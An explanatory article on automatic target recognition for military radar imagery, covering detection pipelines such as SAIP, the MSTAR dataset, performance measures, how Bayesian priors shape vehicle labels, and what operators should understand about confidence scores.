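# Confidence scores and prior knowledge in automatic target recognition, and how operators read them

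## What does an ATR system do, and what is left to the operator?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find objects of military interest in sensor data and work out what they are. The data come from radars, infrared cameras or video cameras, often on an aircraft, and the objects are mostly vehicles such as tanks, armored personnel carriers, trucks and missile launchers. An ATR system gives each object it reports a label, for example "T-72 tank", and many systems also give a number called a confidence score. A human operator then usually examines the image and confirms or rejects the label before others act on it, a step called validation.

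Most ATR systems are therefore less automatic than the name suggests. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* reserves "automatic", in its narrow sense, for unaided processing and uses "aided target recognition" where a human stays in the decision loop and the machine reduces the workload. It classes most ATR systems as aided. The software itself does not require a human in the loop, though. In *Multinomial Pattern Matching*, slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Richards (2020) places recognition in the middle of a "sense-think-act" loop whose output can go either to an analyst or to another machine. If a machine acts on the label directly, the software's errors directly affect the action, whereas if an analyst receives the label, the result depends on both the software and the analyst.

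### Why radar images call for an aid

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it collects along the way, as if it had an antenna as long as the flight path. It produces detailed images from a great distance, by day or night and through cloud, and it produces a great many of them. In the 1990s the planners of the Global Hawk drone expected its radar to cover 140,000 km², roughly the area of North Korea, in one day at a resolution of one meter, according to Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*. At that time seven image analysts (operators trained to read imagery) and a supervisor needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report.

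SAR images are slow to read because they differ from photographs. In an optical image, most of the light reflects diffusely, so a vehicle looks much the same if the camera moves a little. Richards points out that mirror-like reflections dominate in SAR, and that they come and go with small changes of angle. His slides show the same T-72 tank at 25, 26, 27 and 28 degrees, with a different pattern of bright points each time. The brightest spot on a truck may be just the corner where two walls of the cargo bed meet the floor. SAR images also contain speckle, a grain of light and dark dots that forms when echoes from neighboring surfaces interfere. Dudgeon (1998) explains in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* that a change of a few degrees rearranges the speckle but hardly alters the vehicle's outline.

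The images also distort size and distance. Analysts want a wide view because the vehicles' positions relative to each other help identify them, but each vehicle is tiny in a wide view. *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008) gives this as one reason analysts need magnifiers.

Software can keep processing large volumes of fine-grained imagery but has little ability to put an object in context, whereas analysts are good at context but cannot sustain that volume. In *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) based their system's division of labor on this difference. A report on a mobile missile launcher had to go out within five minutes of the first image, which left about two minutes for processing and two for the analyst.

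### One vehicle through the system

Suppose a radar aircraft passes a T-72 standing in a field. Novak's and Sisterson's groups describe a 1990s system called SAIP (Semi-Automated IMINT Processing, where IMINT is image intelligence) that is a useful example to follow because its designers published what happened after each stage. SAIP also uses the standard sequence of prescreening, discrimination and classification, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where SAIP was developed.

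The first stage, which Richards calls the cuer, separates possible targets from the landscape. SAIP's detector looked for objects that were brighter than their surroundings, which included tanks but also many other things. At the setting that Novak and colleagues chose, it found 95% of the test vehicles, along with 905 other objects in 30 km² of terrain, or about 30 per km². Raising the threshold would have removed false detections, but also real vehicles. Novak, Owirka and Netishen had faced the same trade-off in an earlier design, described in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, and left later stages to remove the false detections. In SAIP, a second filter measured properties such as an object's diameter and its share of bright pixels. This filter removed 875 of the 905 false objects and reduced the share of test vehicles retained to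 90%.

What remains goes to the indexer, which proposes what the object might be and which way it is facing. The direction matters because a tank's radar signature looks very different from the side than from the front. SAIP therefore stored 72 templates for each of ten vehicle types, one for every five degrees of heading. To save time, it first made a rough comparison and kept only the five best types and a limited range of headings. Types dropped at this stage were not considered again. In tests, the rough comparison ranked the right type first only 47.8% of the time, but placed it in the top five 95.4% of the time.

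The identifier then compares the object closely with the remaining templates. SAIP sharpened the image of the object and calculated the average squared difference between its pixels and those of each template. It used the smallest difference for each type to give that type a confidence value, and it labeled an object "unknown" if it resembled nothing in the library (the set of types the system has been built to recognize). In one test, the object was a T-72 tank with fuel drums on the back, which the T-72 used for training did not have. SAIP labeled it a T-72 in 133 of 195 images, unknown in 43, and another type in 19. In another, the object was a HMMWV, an American light truck that was not in the library, so the correct label was always "unknown". SAIP labeled it unknown in 84 of 194 images and an M113 personnel carrier in 71. Engineers call such an object, which is not a target but resembles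 one to the sensor, a confuser.

The full chain left only three false alarms in the 30 km² and kept 80% of the vehicles. At that rate, one per 10 km², the 140,000 km² that Global Hawk covers in a day would still produce some 14,000 false alarms. Sisterson and colleagues also found that the rate varied widely from place to place. They measured an average of 170 false alarms per km² straight from the detector, more than five times the detector's figure in the other test.

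Richards adds a last stage, confidence assessment, which turns match scores into a probability for each type. This step can also include assumptions about which vehicles are likely to be present. His own example system is much more cautious. He built it from simulated images of four vehicles and tested it on real images of those four and of one confuser, an anti-aircraft gun. It labeled only 51.6% of the images of the four vehicles, and 89.1% of those labels were correct. It also wrongly labeled 9.2% of the confuser images. Richards says military users will accept missed targets in exchange for few false alarms. An operator using such a system has to remember that an unlabeled object may still be a target.

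### Words for how much the label claims

The field uses different terms depending on how specifically a target is described. Detection means establishing that some target is present. In Dudgeon's account of common usage, classification separates broad classes such as tanks and trucks, recognition separates types such as the T-72 and the M1A1, and identification picks out one individual vehicle, down to the serial number. Dudgeon warns that these definitions are not universal, and other sources do use the terms differently. Richards uses "identifier" for a program that names the type. The textbook chapter describes a program for recognizing people on foot in which a person counted as "identified" once it was clear that he was carrying a large weapon and not, say, a farm tool. Zhou and colleagues note that early papers used "detection" for the first stage alone, while later ones used it for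 everything up to naming the type. A detection or identification rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### MSTAR, the common set of images

Much of the public research on ATR software and its operators uses a single collection of radar images from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force's research laboratory. In the autumn of 1995, an airborne radar imaged rows of military vehicles from every side at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Novak and colleagues used these data for the tests above. The usual public test covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees, according to *Fast Generation of Representative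 Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026).

Modern neural networks identify about 99% of MSTAR images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left. It still scored 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. Training and test images share the same ground around each vehicle, so a network can often identify the vehicle from the ground alone. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but other researchers have reported this finding since 2004. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, the same kind of network scored 22.8% when the test scenes were new to it. A high MSTAR score is therefore weak evidence about performance in the field. MSTAR is still useful for studying operators, because the experimenter knows what every vehicle is and can decide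 which ones the "system" will get wrong.

### Counting the right and wrong answers

An ATR system might examine 1,000 objects, 100 of which are targets, and either flag each object or not. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Not a target | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections | 900 |
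| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Reading along the rows gives the hit rate, 80 out of 100 or 80%, and the false-alarm rate, 90 out of 900 or 10%. Reading down the columns gives the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged objects that are targets, here 80 out of 170 or 47%, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged objects that are not targets, 810 out of 830 or 98%. An operator looking at a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, which the textbook chapter lists under the name of report reliability. Specifications more often give the hit rate, under the name "probability of detection". The two can be far apart, as they are here. (The false alarms per km² in the SAIP tests are a third kind of quantity. Engineers use it because nobody can say how many non-targets a landscape contains.)

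The hit rate and the false-alarm rate also rise and fall together as the threshold for flagging moves, so neither shows on its own how good the system is. Signal detection theory separates two things. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer tells targets from non-targets, and the criterion is how readily the observer says "target". If the evidence from both groups follows normal curves of equal spread, then

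d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. For the table this is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. Now lower the threshold until the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate 20%. The calculation gives 1.28 − (−0.84), which is again 2.12. The system is no better at telling tanks from trucks; it has only become readier to say "tank". The price is 90 more false alarms for ten more hits, and the positive predictive value drops from 47% to 33%. A plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It describes one set of test data, and the same threshold may give different rates on new data.

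These measures apply to people as well as to software.

### The validation decision

A SAIP analyst saw the label, the confidence value, a sharpened image of the object and the templates that had matched it best. The analyst also had maps, signals-intelligence reports and earlier interpretation reports, and could ask for a second radar pass at 0.3-meter resolution. Other displays show much less, perhaps a box around the object and a one-word label. The software may also use information that the operator doesn't see, since an ATR system can work on the full radar signal while the screen shows only its brightness.

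The operator can confirm a false label, which puts a vehicle in the target report that is absent or of a different type, or reject a true one, which removes a real vehicle from the report. Because the system misses targets, the operator usually has to search the unmarked objects too. The SAIP designers, for example, required an analyst to look at all incoming imagery, at least at low resolution.

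Setter and colleagues, at the University of Haifa, tested trained analysts on this task. They placed 10 to 18 MSTAR vehicles in each radar background and drew red ellipses around some of them to imitate an ATR system. Three vehicle types were targets (the T-62 tank and two armored troop vehicles), and two were not (a bulldozer and a truck). Targets made up 80% of the vehicles with ellipses, and 80% of all targets had ellipses. The ellipses had no labels or scores. The analysts could magnify any part of the image, and in half the trials they could view a photograph, a radar image and sketches of each vehicle type.

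The researchers excluded five analysts who did very poorly. The other 20 marked about 79% of the targets and 26 to 27% of the non-targets, at roughly four seconds a vehicle. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4. The results for vehicles with an ellipse are closer to a measure of validation. Among these, analysts confirmed 84% of the true targets and about 40% of the non-targets, a figure that may reflect both the difficulty of the images and some readiness to follow the machine. These rates imply that their review raised the share of true targets among the marked vehicles from 80% to about 89%, but also removed one in six of the targets the system had correctly found. The analysts also found about 60% of the targets the system had missed. Eye tracking of nine analysts on a shorter version of the task showed that they never looked at about 6% of the vehicles.

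## How does prior knowledge of the vehicles in an area change the label?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a vehicle is of a particular type by combining how well the sensor return fits each type with how common each type is in the area. The rule is easiest to derive by counting vehicles, and the figures used here are invented.

On a hypothetical civilian road, 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, 90 are military trucks and 900 are civilian lorries. A radar gets a certain kind of return from 60% of launchers, 20% of military trucks and 10% of lorries. Out of 1,000 vehicles, 114 will produce this return: 6 launchers, 18 military trucks and 90 lorries. Launchers make up 5% of the 114 and lorries 79%, so the best label for the return is "civilian lorry", although a launcher is six times as likely as a lorry to produce it.

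Near a garrison, 200 of every 1,000 vehicles might be launchers, 500 military trucks and 300 lorries. The same return would then come from 120 of the launchers, 100 of the trucks and 30 of the lorries. Launchers are the largest group, at 48%, so the best label is "missile launcher".

The probability of a type before anyone considers the return is its prior. The probability that a vehicle of that type would produce the return is the likelihood. The posterior is the probability of the type given the return. If r is the return and T₁, T₂ and so on are the types, the counting above amounts to

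P(Tᵢ | r) = P(r | Tᵢ) P(Tᵢ) / Σⱼ P(r | Tⱼ) P(Tⱼ).

The top of the fraction is the likelihood times the prior for one vehicle type, and the bottom is the sum of the same product over all types.

| | Likelihood | Prior, garrison | Posterior, garrison | Prior, civilian road | Posterior, civilian road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Military truck | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
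| Civilian lorry | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

On the civilian road there is one launcher for every 90 lorries. The return is six times as likely from a launcher as from a lorry, so the odds of a launcher become 6 to 90, or 1 to 15. Near the garrison the odds start at 2 to 3 and become 12 to 3, or 4 to 1. The sensor multiplies the odds by six in both places, so the labels differ only because the priors differ.

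### What the rule needs from the software

An ATR system starts with match scores, as SAIP did, and has to turn them into likelihoods. *Classification and Tracking of Moving Ground Vehicles* (Nguyen, Kay and colleagues, 2002) describes how a Lincoln Laboratory classifier did this. The researchers compared known vehicles with the stored templates, deliberately using different conditions from those in which the templates were made. They recorded how widely the match errors varied for each vehicle type and fitted normal curves to the logarithms of the errors. For a new vehicle, these curves give the likelihood of its match errors under each type. The classifier combined these likelihoods with fixed priors and showed the operator the posteriors.

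The posteriors always add up to 1 over the types on the list, even if the vehicle is of some other type. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for two vehicles, the M1 tank and the M109 howitzer, to which they added a class called "other". When they set the prior for "other" to zero, the classifier had to call every vehicle an M1 or an M109. Even a small prior let it reject returns that fitted neither. As this prior rose, fewer returns were labeled M1 or M109, and the number labeled M109 fell faster. In a larger test, false classifications fell below 1% only when the prior for "other" was close to 1, and the classifier then recognized far fewer real targets.

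Leaving priors out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming that every vehicle type is equally common. If the software scales the three likelihoods in the example so that they add up to 1, the launcher gets 0.67, the truck 0.22 and the lorry 0.11. Those are the correct posteriors for a place where the three types are equally common. On the civilian road, this software would label all 114 returns "launcher" and be wrong about 108 of them. A neural network trained on equal numbers of images of each type tends to have the same assumption built in, without anyone having written it down.

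### Where priors come from

In principle, priors come from counting vehicles. *Data Fusion on Target Taxonomies* (2022), a patent application from the American aerospace company Goodrich, calculates the prior for each vehicle type by dividing the number of vehicles of that type in a theater of operations by the number in the broader group it belongs to. If nobody has counts, experts can supply the proportions. When someone confirms a vehicle independently, for instance by seeing it on the ground, the system adds one to the counts for that type and for the broader groups that contain it.

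Military intelligence on the forces present is the obvious source for such numbers, because a unit's equipment is often known even when its position isn't. Roads are another source, as the civilian road in the example shows. Terrain databases can also help at the detection stage, before the vehicle type is identified. Greig and Denny (2003), in *Knowledge-based methods for small object detection in SAR images*, reduced false alarms by combining terrain databases with the shadows that objects cast and with changes between images.

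Some of this knowledge can come from the image itself. McConnell and Oliver (1999), in *Segmentation-based target detection in SAR*, divided each image into regions before searching for targets, so that the detector would not mistake structure in the landscape for a vehicle. On real backgrounds, this produced considerably fewer false detections than a standard detector and lost no targets. On a uniform background, which has no structure to exploit, it performed the same as an ideal version of the standard detector. Earlier images of the same scene can help too. Letham, Robertson and Connor, in *Contextual smoothing of image segmentation*, first sorted the pixels of a rural scene roughly into classes, then used spatial context and earlier frames in a Bayesian calculation to smooth the result. They report significantly better results than with the rough sorting alone.

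In *Bayesian multiple-look updating applied to the SHARP ATR system*, a study for the US Air Force, Ressler, Williams and colleagues note that the densities of ground vehicles are typically unknown. They gave every type, including a class for unknown vehicles, the same prior. They found the likelihood for the unknown class difficult to estimate because it depends on which other vehicles drive in the region. Local knowledge therefore affects the likelihoods as well as the priors.

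Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this kind of knowledge can help. Their classifier had to pick out a Scud missile launcher, and it kept confusing the launcher with the M978, an American military truck of similar length. When set to detect 80% of launchers, it correctly rejected 80% of other vehicles. The researchers then gave it a template for the M978 and split the prior for "other" between the M978 and everything else. At the same detection rate, it now rejected 90% of other vehicles, which halved the false alarms.

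### Hedges, woodland edges and neighboring vehicles

A prior can also vary across an image. Military vehicles often travel in groups and park in fields close to hedges and woodland edges for cover. Blacknell (2001), in *Contextual information in SAR target detection*, built both patterns into a detector. A standard detector tests whether each pixel's brightness more likely comes from a target or from the background, given a prior for each. Blacknell kept this test but made the prior for a target depend on the surroundings.

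Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pixel in open ground has a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to a target, and a pixel beside a hedge has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both pixels have a brightness that a target is 500 times as likely as background to produce. The probability of a target is then about 5% in the open and 33% beside the hedge. A detector with a cutoff of 20% would report only the pixel beside the hedge.

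Groups are harder to handle because the influence runs both ways. If a vehicle makes a target nearby more likely, then a possible target nearby also makes the vehicle more likely. The software has to calculate the probabilities together, or two bright rocks could be mistaken for targets because each makes the other seem more likely to be one.

Blacknell reports that performance improved by about 13% when the detector made full use of the context. The test used simulated images, in which someone had to decide where to put the vehicles. The result shows how much context can help when vehicles behave as the model assumes, but the test did not measure how often real crews park beside hedges.

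When there are several such influences, a Bayesian network helps keep track of what depends on what. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow for a direct influence. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The missing arrows determine which quantities are independent of each other, as Krieg explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Belief Networks*. Copsey and Webb (2002) used these networks to bring context into ATR in *Bayesian Networks for Incorporation of Contextual Information in Target Recognition Systems*.

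A very small network can show how context and vehicle type can interact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a missile unit is using the civilian road. If it is, 10% of the vehicles on the road are launchers, and if not, none are. Multiplying the two percentages gives the launcher prior of 0.01 used above. If somebody on the ground then confirms that one vehicle is a launcher, the unit must be there, so the launcher prior for the next vehicle rises to 0.10. If that vehicle gives the same return as before, and trucks and lorries remain in the same proportion to each other, its launcher posterior is 0.38 instead of 0.05.

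An unconfirmed return should have much less effect. After the first return alone, the chance that the unit is present rises only from 10% to 14%, and the prior probability that the next vehicle is a launcher rises from 0.010 to 0.014. Software that treated its own "launcher" labels as confirmed would greatly overstate the chance of finding more launchers.

The meaning of "context" varies in this literature. Situ, Friend and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Features and Bayesian Belief Networks*, use "contextual features" to mean the shape of the target itself, not its surroundings, so their gains in accuracy are not evidence that knowledge of the area helps.

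### Several looks and several sensors

The posterior after one look can serve as the prior for the next. On the civilian road, a second independent look with the same likelihoods raises the probability of a launcher from 0.05 to 0.22. A third raises it to 0.57, which makes "launcher" the best label despite the low initial prior.

Ressler and colleagues tested this procedure on range profiles, which record the strength of the echo at each distance along a vehicle. A radar can get a range profile from a moving vehicle, whereas a SAR image normally requires the vehicle to stand still. The researchers made profiles from MSTAR images of nine vehicle types and left one type out of the library at a time to stand in for an unknown vehicle. They compared Bayes' rule with a simpler procedure that averaged the match errors over all looks. When the system was set to label 90% of the vehicles in its library,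 rightly or wrongly, the averaging method also labeled 32% of the unknown vehicles after ten looks, compared with 8% for Bayes' rule.

The rule does better because it gives more weight to informative looks. A look changes the posteriors a lot if it fits one type well and the others badly, but not at all if it fits every type equally well. Averaging gives both kinds of look the same weight. With three looks or fewer, however, averaging did better when the system was labeling more than 60% of known vehicles. Converting match scores into probabilities added noise, which took several looks to cancel out.

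The test conditions were favorable. The eight library types and "unknown" each had a prior of one in nine, and if each type supplied a similar number of profiles, about one in nine test vehicles really was unknown. That prior for "unknown" would be much too low on a road where most vehicles are outside the library. The profiles also came from stationary vehicles, so they lacked the effects of turning wheels and vibration. The result is good evidence for combining looks by Bayes' rule, but it provides no evidence about the value of local priors, which the study did not use.

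Repeated looks help only if they are all of the same vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues simulated radar detections of an M1 tank and an M109 howitzer driving close together on a straight road, using recorded movements of real vehicles. The tracker could have confused the two on 130 occasions. It did so 27 times using position and movement alone, and 12 times when it also compared range profiles. After each mistake, evidence from the tank would count toward the identity of the howitzer. The researchers call for harder scenarios before anyone relies on the size of the improvement.

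Different sensors can contribute in the same way as long as each supplies likelihoods for the same list of types, but this isn't always straightforward. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001) describes a ship's receiver that picks up radar emissions from an aircraft. The receiver may identify the kind of radar, but several types of aircraft may carry it. A Bayesian system would divide the evidence evenly among those types. Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative, assigns the evidence to the group as a whole and leaves open how to divide it.

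Peri compared Bayes' rule and Dempster-Shafer in a simulation with four targets. Bayes' rule performed well when the system had the right probability curves for its sensors, and worse when the curves were wrong. In one version of the simulation, the two methods did equally well with the right curves, and Dempster-Shafer did slightly better with the wrong ones. The choice of method therefore depends partly on how much engineers trust their curves. Good curves are also hard to get. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems* (2023) says that it is difficult to collect enough real sensor data over a large range of operating conditions, and the laboratory supplements real data with synthetic images and scale models.

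### Labels at different levels of detail

Sensors may also label the same vehicle at different levels of detail. A blurred image may support only "tank", while a sharp one supports "T-72". The Goodrich application arranges labels in a tree, in which a T-72 is a main battle tank, which is a military vehicle, which is a ground vehicle. If the branches directly below a label cover every possibility, its probability is the sum of theirs. In the three-vehicle example, the probability of "military vehicle" is the launcher's plus the truck's, or 0.88 near the garrison and 0.21 on the civilian road. An operator can therefore be fairly sure that the vehicle near the garrison is military, even though the probability that it is a launcher is slightly below one half.

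The tree allows a label at one level to change the probabilities at another. In one of the application's examples, two recognition programs examine a tank called the T17, which comes in two versions. One program reports version 1 with a score of 0.9, and the other reports version 2 with the same score. Under the prior, 70% of T17s are version 1. After combining the reports with the prior, the method gives version 1 a probability of 0.58 and version 2 a probability of 0.35. The T17 label gets a probability of 0.93 because both reports identify the vehicle as a T17, whichever version it is.

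Under the application, a user asks for a type of vehicle and sets a desired confidence. If the combined figure falls short, the system can redirect an aircraft or a camera to take another look. If the figure is above the desired level, the options include targeting the vehicle with a munition. A change in the prior could move a vehicle above or below that level without any change in the sensor data.

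### Counting the same evidence twice

The gain from a second look depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose someone feeds the first image from the civilian road into the system again by mistake. The image contains no new information, so the probability of a launcher should stay at 0.05. Software that treats the repeat as a new look will raise the probability to 0.22, and a second repeat will change the label to "launcher".

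In real cases, it is less obvious that evidence is being counted twice. Two radar looks from almost the same angle contain nearly the same pattern of echoes, so they are not independent. Ressler and colleagues put the minimum separation for independence at about 0.3 degrees for vehicles of this size and their radar's wavelength. An analyst may also read an intelligence report of a launcher on the road without knowing that it came from the same radar image. If the report goes into the prior and the image into the likelihood, the image counts twice.

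Several programs working on one image create a similar problem. The Goodrich application treats their outputs as independent, arguing that most of the error comes from the mismatch between each program's model and the real vehicle, not from noise in the shared image. This is plausible if the programs work very differently, but two programs trained on the same pictures of clean, undamaged tanks may make the same mistake about a muddy one. A Sandia report, *Probabilistic fusion of ATR results*, instead allows for outputs that depend on each other and uses training data to set the parameters of the combined test. This test did better than several alternatives in a brief simulation.

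A system can also count the prior twice, which pushes the answer the other way. Suppose two sensors independently observe the vehicle on the civilian road. Each has its own ATR system, which applies the road's priors and reports a launcher posterior of 0.05. If someone combines the two reports by multiplying the posteriors for each type and scaling the results to add up to 1, the launcher posterior drops to 0.004. The correct answer is 0.22, because there were two pieces of evidence for a launcher but only one set of priors. To avoid this, each system should pass on its likelihoods, or the person combining the results should divide out one copy of the prior. An operator who mentally lowers a score that already includes the prior makes a similar mistake.

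Operators therefore need to know whether a score already includes a prior, because the difference can be large for a rare type. In one example, the Goodrich application gives the M1 tank a prior of 0.002. Suppose a program reports an M1 with a score of 0.85. If the score reflects only the sensor evidence (0.85 for an M1 against 0.15 for anything else), Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 0.01. If the score is already a posterior based on the right prior, the probability of an M1 is 0.85.

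### For and against explicit priors

The main argument for writing priors down is that the software always uses some prior, even when none is stated. Users can inspect an explicit prior and change it without retraining the software when the radar moves from a garrison to a civilian road. An explicit prior also keeps false alarms from overwhelming the operator where targets are rare.

The objection to using priors is that they make expected vehicles easier to find and unexpected ones harder. A launcher on a civilian road may be what a commander most needs to know about, but the prior makes the system less likely to identify it. Six of the 114 similar returns from the road are launchers, and the system labels all six "civilian lorry". An opponent who can guess the priors also has a reason to put launchers where they are thought unlikely, which would make the priors inaccurate.

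The Goodrich application says that a very small prior "acts as a bias" that takes "an overwhelming amount of evidence" to overcome. In its example, a score of 0.85 for a type with a prior of 0.105 produces a posterior of only 0.40. To offset this, the application interprets incoming scores as though they rested on a neutral prior of 0.5 or, for specific types, on a prior well above the real one. For the M1 it uses 0.05 in place of 0.002, so a single score of 0.85 gives a posterior of about 0.18. The application justifies this by saying that it works better in practice and gives more intuitive results. But intuition is a poor test here, since people find it hard to believe that a high score can go with a low probability. The adjusted posterior also can no longer be clearly interpreted as the share of such vehicles that are M1s.

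A better reply is to separate how likely a launcher is from how much missing one matters. Suppose that overlooking a launcher is 20 times as bad as taking an unnecessary second look at a lorry. A second look is worthwhile whenever the probability of a launcher exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The return on the civilian road has a 5.3% probability of being a launcher, so the system should flag it for a second look even though the most probable label is "civilian lorry". Inflating the prior might have led to the same second look, but it would also have given the operator a false probability.

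Further evidence can also overcome a low prior, as the three looks at the launcher showed. In another Goodrich example, three reports bring the probability that a vehicle is a tank to 0.92. A conflicting report then makes "tank" and "truck" about equally likely, and two more reports make "truck" the more likely label. But a type with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the sensor records, so every type that could be present, including the unknown class, needs a prior above zero. An unexpected launcher may also never get another look if the system directs its sensors only toward vehicles that already have high posteriors.

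The same difficulty can affect the priors if they are updated from experience. Suppose the system counts only vehicles whose labels an operator has confirmed, and operators mostly see the vehicles the priors favored. The common types will then gain counts and the rare ones won't, regardless of what is on the road. Goodrich requires independent confirmation, which protects against part of this because a person on the ground does not depend on the radar label. It does not help with vehicles that nobody checks. To correct for those, someone would have to examine a random sample of the vehicles the system had dismissed.

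## What does a confidence figure mean?

Engineers use "confidence" for posteriors, for scores that leave out the prior, and for several other quantities. The same detection can have a different value for each, so an operator who sees only the number can't tell how often labels with that number are right.

### Five figures for one detection

The table uses the earlier example of the return from the civilian road, where launchers are rare. It gives five invented figures that someone might report as the confidence in the label "missile launcher".

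| Quantity | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Match score | 0.4 | How far the image departs from the launcher template (lower is better) |
| Softmax output | 0.67 | A neural network's score for "launcher" relative to its scores for the other types |
| Posterior | 0.05 | The share of launchers among vehicles on this road that give this return |
| Average accuracy in tests | 0.90 | The share of all the system's test labels that were right |
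| Analyst's assurance | 0.30 | How sure one person is after considering everything available |

The match score uses the scale of the matching program Richards describes. The program sorts an image's pixels into bands of relative brightness, looks up a penalty for each pixel in the template, and adds the penalties. Engineers then adjust the totals so that real examples of the type score around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, while other objects score far higher. A score of 0.4 is therefore ordinary for a launcher, and about a third of real launchers would score worse. But the score doesn't measure how many lorries would score equally well.

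The softmax output comes from a neural network, whose last layer produces one number for each type, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmaxᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the logits are 2.0 for the launcher, 0.9 for the truck and 0.2 for the lorry, the exponentials are 7.4, 2.5 and 1.2, and the outputs are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. These look like probabilities, and some theory supports reading them that way. Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, proved that training a network to minimize squared error, a common method, pushes its outputs toward posterior probabilities in the limit. A real network only approximates that limit, and the posteriors are for the mix of vehicles in the training images, not the mix on the road.

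Average accuracy is the same for every label, whether the image is clear or blurred. It describes the system and the test set together.

The analyst's confidence can draw on information the software never receives, such as a report that launchers in the region travel with an escort. A person can also be confident in the software itself. In *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (2023), a pilot study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an expert studied a sample of events that a machine-learning program had classified. He then rated his confidence that it could classify similar events and gave a reason for each rating. The resulting scores are human judgments about kinds of events, but an operator who saw them on a screen could easily mistake them for the program's own output.

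Leap's literature review includes stranger measures. One, from speech recognition, divides the distance to the second-best match by the distance to the best, so it has no upper limit. Another, for combined classifiers, sometimes gave more than 90% to each of two labels for the same object. Even measures defined as probabilities can differ. *Practical measures of confidence for acoustic identification of ground vehicles* (2005), a Sandia paper, compares several definitions of the probability that a vehicle belongs to a target class. The meaning of each depends on its assumptions about non-targets, which are hard to sample because they include anything else that might drive past.

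### Sandia's framework

A match score describes the fit between an image and one template. An operator needs to know whether the label is right, which also depends on how well the other possible labels fit. Suppose lower scores mean better matches, and an image scores 0.4 against the T-72 template and 0.5 against the T-62 template. The image is a good match for a T-72, but it matches a T-62 almost as well. If the scores follow the normal curve that Richards gives and the two tanks are equally common, the probability of a T-72 is only about 51%. If another image scores 1.5 against the T-72 template and 8 against every other, the T-72 match is worse, but the vehicle is almost certainly a T-72 if it is in the library at all.

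Sandia's work on confidence centers on this comparison between rival hypotheses. In *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, Richards, Bow and Bray (2003) argued that each label should come with a confidence figure that accounts for the competing hypotheses, and that ATR researchers had mostly ignored the need for one. Twenty years later, in *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, Richards still called the subject understudied, and blamed this partly on a lack of careful thought about what confidence should represent. His framework starts from a few axioms about what confidence means and derives equations that link it to information nearly every ATR system already produces.

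Leap summarizes the principles of the earlier version. Confidence should lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over the hypotheses, so that an analyst can interpret it without knowing how the software works. Because priors are often unknown, Richards and his co-authors built their measure on likelihoods, with a weight λ for each hypothesis in place of its prior. On that description, the confidence in type Tᵢ after a return r has the form

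confidenceᵢ = λᵢ P(r | Tᵢ) / Σⱼ λⱼ P(r | Tⱼ).

This is Bayes' rule with the weight λ in place of the prior. Leap objects that λ "looks suspiciously like a prior probability", and he is right, because someone still has to choose the weights, and equal weights give the same result as equal priors.

Sandia's engineers seem to have met the same problem in practice. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, note that the laboratory's older identification software could not calculate confidence correctly unless someone knew the ratio of targets to confusers. They say the newer software gives each match a "quality score". Measuring how well an image fits a template doesn't require that ratio, but it doesn't give the probability that the label is right.

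Richards divides the work into two stages. Engineers characterize the system in advance, so the software needs only a simple calculation for each new object. His slides on the matching program show the kind of data the first stage requires. Images of vehicles in the library show how often a template accepts its own type, and images of other vehicles show how often it accepts a confuser. Templates can differ greatly. In an illustration on the slides, one accepts 95% of its targets and 40% of confusers, while another accepts 10% of its targets and 1% of confusers.

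Suppose trials show that 9% of T-72s, and 2% of all other objects that reach the identifier, score between 1.0 and 1.5 against the T-72 template. A new object scores 1.2. The software looks up the two percentages and weights them by how common the two groups are. If they are equally common, the confidence in "T-72" is 9/(9 + 2), or 82%. If there are 20 other objects for every T-72, it is 9/(9 + 40), or 18%. The 2% depends on which other objects the engineers included in their trials. If they left out a truck that resembles a T-72 on radar, the confidence will be too high wherever that truck is common.

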